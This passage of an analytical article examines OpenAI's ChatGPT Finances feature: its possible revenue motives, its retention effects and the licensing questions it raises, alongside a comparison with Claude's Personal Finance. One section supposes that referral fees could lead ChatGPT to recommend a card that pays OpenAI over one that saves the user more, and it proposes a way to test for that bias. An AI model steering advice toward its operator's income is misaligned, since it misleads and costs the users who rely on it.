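The fintech publication Tearsheet came close to this explanation when it suggested that OpenAI's scale and Plaid's reach might finally make free money tools work. Sacra had earlier argued more generally that a large company can offer budgeting as one feature among many. Mehta adds that OpenAI has a reason to try, since people already ask general chatbots about health and money and AI companies are building specialized products in response.

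Budgeting apps bring in little money, which counts against this explanation. Monarch's annual recurring revenue is $100 million, while Credit Karma's revenue was about $2.63 billion in Intuit's last fiscal year, some 26 times as much. If OpenAI wanted to earn money from consumer finance, referral sites like Credit Karma would be a much better target. OpenAI also offers Finances for free, so a customer who switches from Monarch doesn't bring in a subscription unless they upgrade.

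The features OpenAI has added also count against the idea that it will replace Monarch. To do that, it would need a shared view for couples, fixed rules for sorting transactions and a way to import old records. It has instead added credit scores to Finances and a separate wallet for purchases, which are more useful for lending and shopping than for budgeting.

If OpenAI adds the missing household view and an import tool for Monarch or YNAB files, it is probably trying to win those apps' customers. A fall in Monarch's subscriptions would be weaker evidence of intent, because OpenAI could take customers from Monarch without trying to.

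### Is OpenAI preparing for referral fees or advertising?

Ridhi Shetty of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out that OpenAI hadn't ruled out using financial data for advertising. Librarian Capital, writing for investors, thinks AI threatens Credit Karma, which depends on referral fees. Anthropic, which sells a competing assistant, tells users that Claude has no sponsored recommendations, "so your money questions get a straight answer."

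The cost of serving free users gives OpenAI a good reason to look for this kind of income. If 12 million people linked their accounts and 5% of them took out one card a year through ChatGPT, a $100 fee per card would bring in $60 million. At a hypothetical price of $3 per household, OpenAI would pay Plaid $36 million, leaving $24 million for running the model and for Intuit's share.

The fees could also make the advice worse. If one card would save a user $200 a year and pay OpenAI nothing, while another would save the user $120 and pay OpenAI $100, an honest assistant would recommend the first. But OpenAI would earn more from the second, and few users would notice the lost $80.

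But OpenAI hasn't released the card applications, and it has never said it would take a fee for them. Intuit already pays to use OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could profit from the partnership without charging for each referral. The delay might mean OpenAI or Intuit has lost interest in the idea.

Researchers could test for bias without OpenAI's help. Before card applications launch, they could describe 50 invented customers to ChatGPT, ask it several times to recommend a card for each, and record the answers. They could then repeat the test after the launch. If the share of recommended cards that Intuit offers rose from 40% to 80% while the cards' terms stayed the same, the likely cause would be payment or partnership. OpenAI could settle the question faster by labeling the offers it earns money from.

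### Does Finances keep people using ChatGPT?

Before Finances existed, trade publications saw OpenAI's acquisition of Roi as a sign of its growing focus on personalized consumer products. FinTech Global's *OpenAI acquires Roi to boost personalised AI finance* (2025) repeated this view from The Tech Portal, and The Paypers read the deal in a similar way. Roi's chief executive, Vishwajith, had also spoken of building a personalized financial experience at OpenAI.

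With account data, ChatGPT can give advice it couldn't give before. BenefitsPRO gives the example of telling someone exactly which credit card to pay off first and how much to pay. A user who finds this helpful may come back to ChatGPT with other questions and will have more to lose by leaving.

Even a small effect on cancellations would be valuable. If 5% of Plus subscribers cancel each month, the average subscription lasts 20 months and brings in $400. If Finances cut the rate to 4%, the average would be 25 months and $500. OpenAI would earn an extra $100 per subscriber, about what Monarch earns from a subscriber in a year, without selling anything new.

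Linked accounts may not do much to keep users on ChatGPT, because Claude also uses Plaid and a user can connect the same bank there in a few minutes. ChatGPT's financial memories are harder to move, because the user would have to explain details such as a loan from their parents or a plan to buy a car again. OpenAI also says that it uses these memories specifically for financial conversations, which limits how much they could improve ChatGPT's answers about other topics, such as holidays or job offers.

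The October release also complicates the argument. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to retain paying subscribers, it could have left Finances on the paid plans. Giving the feature to everyone removed one reason to pay for Plus. OpenAI may have decided that more frequent use by free members was worth more. But free use earns money only if they later upgrade, see ads or buy something, so the aim of keeping people in ChatGPT could easily lead to advertising.

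OpenAI could measure the feature's effect on cancellations by showing the Finances button to a random half of new Plus subscribers and comparing the two groups a year later. Comparing people who link accounts with people who don't would be misleading, because those who link probably already like ChatGPT more. Outsiders can watch for OpenAI using financial memories in ordinary conversations, which would suggest it values them for more than financial advice.

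### Could ChatGPT bring fintech companies more customers?

OpenAI's partners make this argument most confidently. Intuit's chief executive, Sasan Goodarzi, described the partnership as "unlocking growth for both companies" in OpenAI's November 2025 announcement. Plaid's chief technology officer, Will Robinson, said that every company in fintech and banking was already thinking about how to respond to people's interest in managing money with AI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Taps Plaid to Connect Bank Accounts*. Both had reasons to sound enthusiastic, since Intuit had just agreed to pay OpenAI for its models and Plaid sells the connections those companies would need.

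There is some support for the view that OpenAI will work with financial companies rather than displace them. Intuit's apps already work in ChatGPT, and Monarch customers can use their Monarch data there. OpenAI also wants financial firms as customers. *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services* (Forlini, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had developed a version of ChatGPT for them with Morgan Stanley. A company selling software to banks has some reason to avoid taking their retail customers, though it may decide to do both.

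A chatbot is a narrower sales channel than a comparison site. NerdWallet can list 20 credit cards on a page, and a lender in eighth place still gets some applications. If ChatGPT names only two cards, the other 18 lenders may get none. OpenAI would also decide which companies can offer products there and could change the terms later, much as a change in search rankings can reduce a website's traffic. The channel could therefore be excellent for Intuit but bad for fintech companies as a group.

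To see whether ChatGPT brings Intuit extra business, we would need to know how many approved applicants were new to Credit Karma. If Intuit reported 500,000 approvals through ChatGPT, but 400,000 of those people already had a Credit Karma account and would have applied there anyway, the real gain would be only 100,000. We would also want to know whether NerdWallet and smaller companies can offer card applications in ChatGPT on the same terms as Intuit.

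### What would OpenAI need a license for?

American law treats general help with money very differently from selling financial products, which helps explain why OpenAI plans to work through partners. The table gives the usual rules, which have exceptions and vary by state.

| What ChatGPT might do | What the company behind it would usually need |
|---|---|
| Explain which card debt to pay first | No financial license |
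| Give paid, personal advice on which shares to sell | Registration as an investment adviser |
| Carry out the sale of those shares | Registration as a broker-dealer |
| Lend money | A bank charter or state lending licenses |
| Arrange a mortgage | State mortgage licenses |
| Transfer customers' money | State money transmitter licenses, or a licensed partner |

Investment advice is the least clear case for Finances. The federal definition of an investment adviser covers people who advise others on securities, such as shares and funds, as a business and for pay. It excludes publishers, and in 1985 the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to newsletters that gave every reader the same advice. An answer based on one person's linked portfolio looks much less like those newsletters, so the exclusion may not cover it.

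Whether OpenAI must register as an investment adviser depends on what it does, so its statement that ChatGPT is not a registered adviser doesn't settle the matter. Telling a user that 72% of their money is in shares is probably legally safe. Telling a Plus subscriber to sell $12,000 of a particular fund is riskier, because OpenAI chooses the advice and the subscriber pays for the service. Registration would also legally require OpenAI to act in the client's interest, which would be hard to reconcile with undisclosed referral fees.

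OpenAI could pass on credit card applications without becoming a lender, because the bank that issues the card makes the loan and decides whom to approve. Mortgages are harder because federal law restricts payments for referring borrowers. If OpenAI applied for licenses in its own name, that would be a clear sign that it wanted to offer financial products itself rather than through Intuit.

### What does Claude's version suggest about OpenAI's motives?

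Anthropic began rolling out Personal Finance in Claude on November 5, 2026, 34 days after OpenAI started opening Finances to free users. The two features are similar, but Anthropic ruled out some of the ways OpenAI might make money from Finances.

| | Finances in ChatGPT | Personal Finance in Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it in the US | Free and paying users | Paying subscribers on individual plans |
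| Bank connections | Plaid | Plaid |
| Investments | Holdings and performance | Account balances only |
| Credit score | From Experian | None announced |
| Use of chats for training | Depends on the user's general setting | None in the finance section |
| Ads | Not mentioned at launch | None |
| Cards and loans | Applications planned through Intuit | None of its own |

The entries for Claude come mainly from Anthropic's *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026). A user can connect up to 16 banks, and Claude can read up to two years of transactions. In Anthropic's example, a user asks how much money will be left before payday. Claude finds four payments due before then and calculates that $1,393.22 will remain. It can also build a spending chart or a calendar of bills on request.

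Claude can't read interest rates, so it would struggle to say which card to pay off first. It could estimate the rates from past charges. If a card with a steady balance of $2,000 cost $40 in interest last month, the rate is about 24% a year. But the estimate would be too low if an introductory offer covered part of the balance, so the user would do better to look up the real rate.

Anthropic offers bank linking in Claude and has promised no ads, so an AI company can find the feature worthwhile without advertising income. That makes the feature alone poor evidence that OpenAI is preparing an ad business. Offering it to free users is better evidence, because Claude's subscription fees can cover the cost of the data, while OpenAI has to pay for free users from some other source.

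Anthropic also depends less on consumers than OpenAI does. Its growth has come mainly from businesses, as Sherwood News noted when Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads and made commercials, including one for the Super Bowl, about how unpleasant ads in AI chats could be. Anthropic gives up less by refusing ads than OpenAI would, and it gets a selling point. The promise still has some value to users, although Anthropic could change its policy later. PYMNTS reported that the finance launch came ahead of the company's planned stock market listing, and shareholders may eventually want more income from consumers.

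Anthropic's promise about training covers only conversations in the Personal Finance section of Claude. Elsewhere, the user's ordinary privacy settings apply, so someone who copies a spending summary into a normal chat to ask for a second opinion may unknowingly allow Anthropic to train on it.

Anthropic is exploring work with licensed professionals and regulated financial firms, according to EconoTimes, but has given no timetable. If it goes ahead, Claude might also go from answering questions to helping people act on the answers. The important difference would then be whether those firms pay Anthropic for referring customers.

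### Anthony Pompliano's accusation

About an hour after Anthropic announced its feature, the crypto investor Anthony Pompliano alleged on X that Anthropic employees had been asking engineers at his start-up, Silvia, about its technology and plans since April. Silvia also lets customers link accounts and ask questions about their money. Pompliano said one of those employees told Silvia, days before the launch, that Anthropic was preparing a competing product.

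Pompliano attached no messages or screenshots to his accusation, according to EconoTimes' *Pompliano Says Anthropic Sought Sensitive Details From Silvia Engineers* (2026). Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly, though the accusation is serious enough to deserve a reply. Large technology companies sometimes talk to start-ups about a partnership or a purchase and then build the product themselves, and a small company has little power to stop them.

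The similarity between the products proves little, because OpenAI and the AI search company Perplexity had both launched bank linking by mid-May, and Anthropic could have got the general idea from either. The accusation would be much stronger if Pompliano could show that Claude contained something Silvia had planned but never announced. Dated messages would also show whether the engineers knew they were talking to a possible competitor, and whether any agreement limited what Anthropic could do with the information.

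The two products may also suit different people. Silvia reports more than 20,000 investors and over $60 billion in linked assets, an average of about $3 million each. Claude can't see which shares someone owns, so for now it would be a poor replacement for a service aimed at investors that wealthy.

### Is account linking becoming standard?

Bank-linked finance features are becoming common among AI assistants in the United States, though companies differ in how they get the data and who can use it. Perplexity added a Plaid connection to its consumer finance service on May 14, according to The Next Web, one day before OpenAI launched Finances. Claude followed, bringing the total to three assistants within six months.

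Google has taken a different approach with Gemini, which can analyze spending through Google Wallet, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*. If Gemini sees only what passes through Wallet, it would miss a rent payment from a checking account and couldn't tell users how much they have left until payday. But Google wouldn't have to persuade people to link a bank, which may be the hardest part. Microsoft, Meta and xAI's plans for their assistants are less clear.

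Keverenge also notes that Bank of America recently warned customers not to share their banking passwords with AI assistants. The warning doesn't apply to linking accounts through Plaid, because neither ChatGPT nor Claude receives the password. But customers could easily confuse the two, and a bank that wanted to discourage linking would have little reason to correct them.

If bank linking becomes standard, it will do less to help OpenAI keep users, because every major assistant could read the same accounts. The companies would then have to compete on the quality of their advice, on privacy, or on what their assistants can do after giving an answer. Linking would be closer to standard if Anthropic offered its feature to free users or Google let Gemini connect to outside bank accounts.
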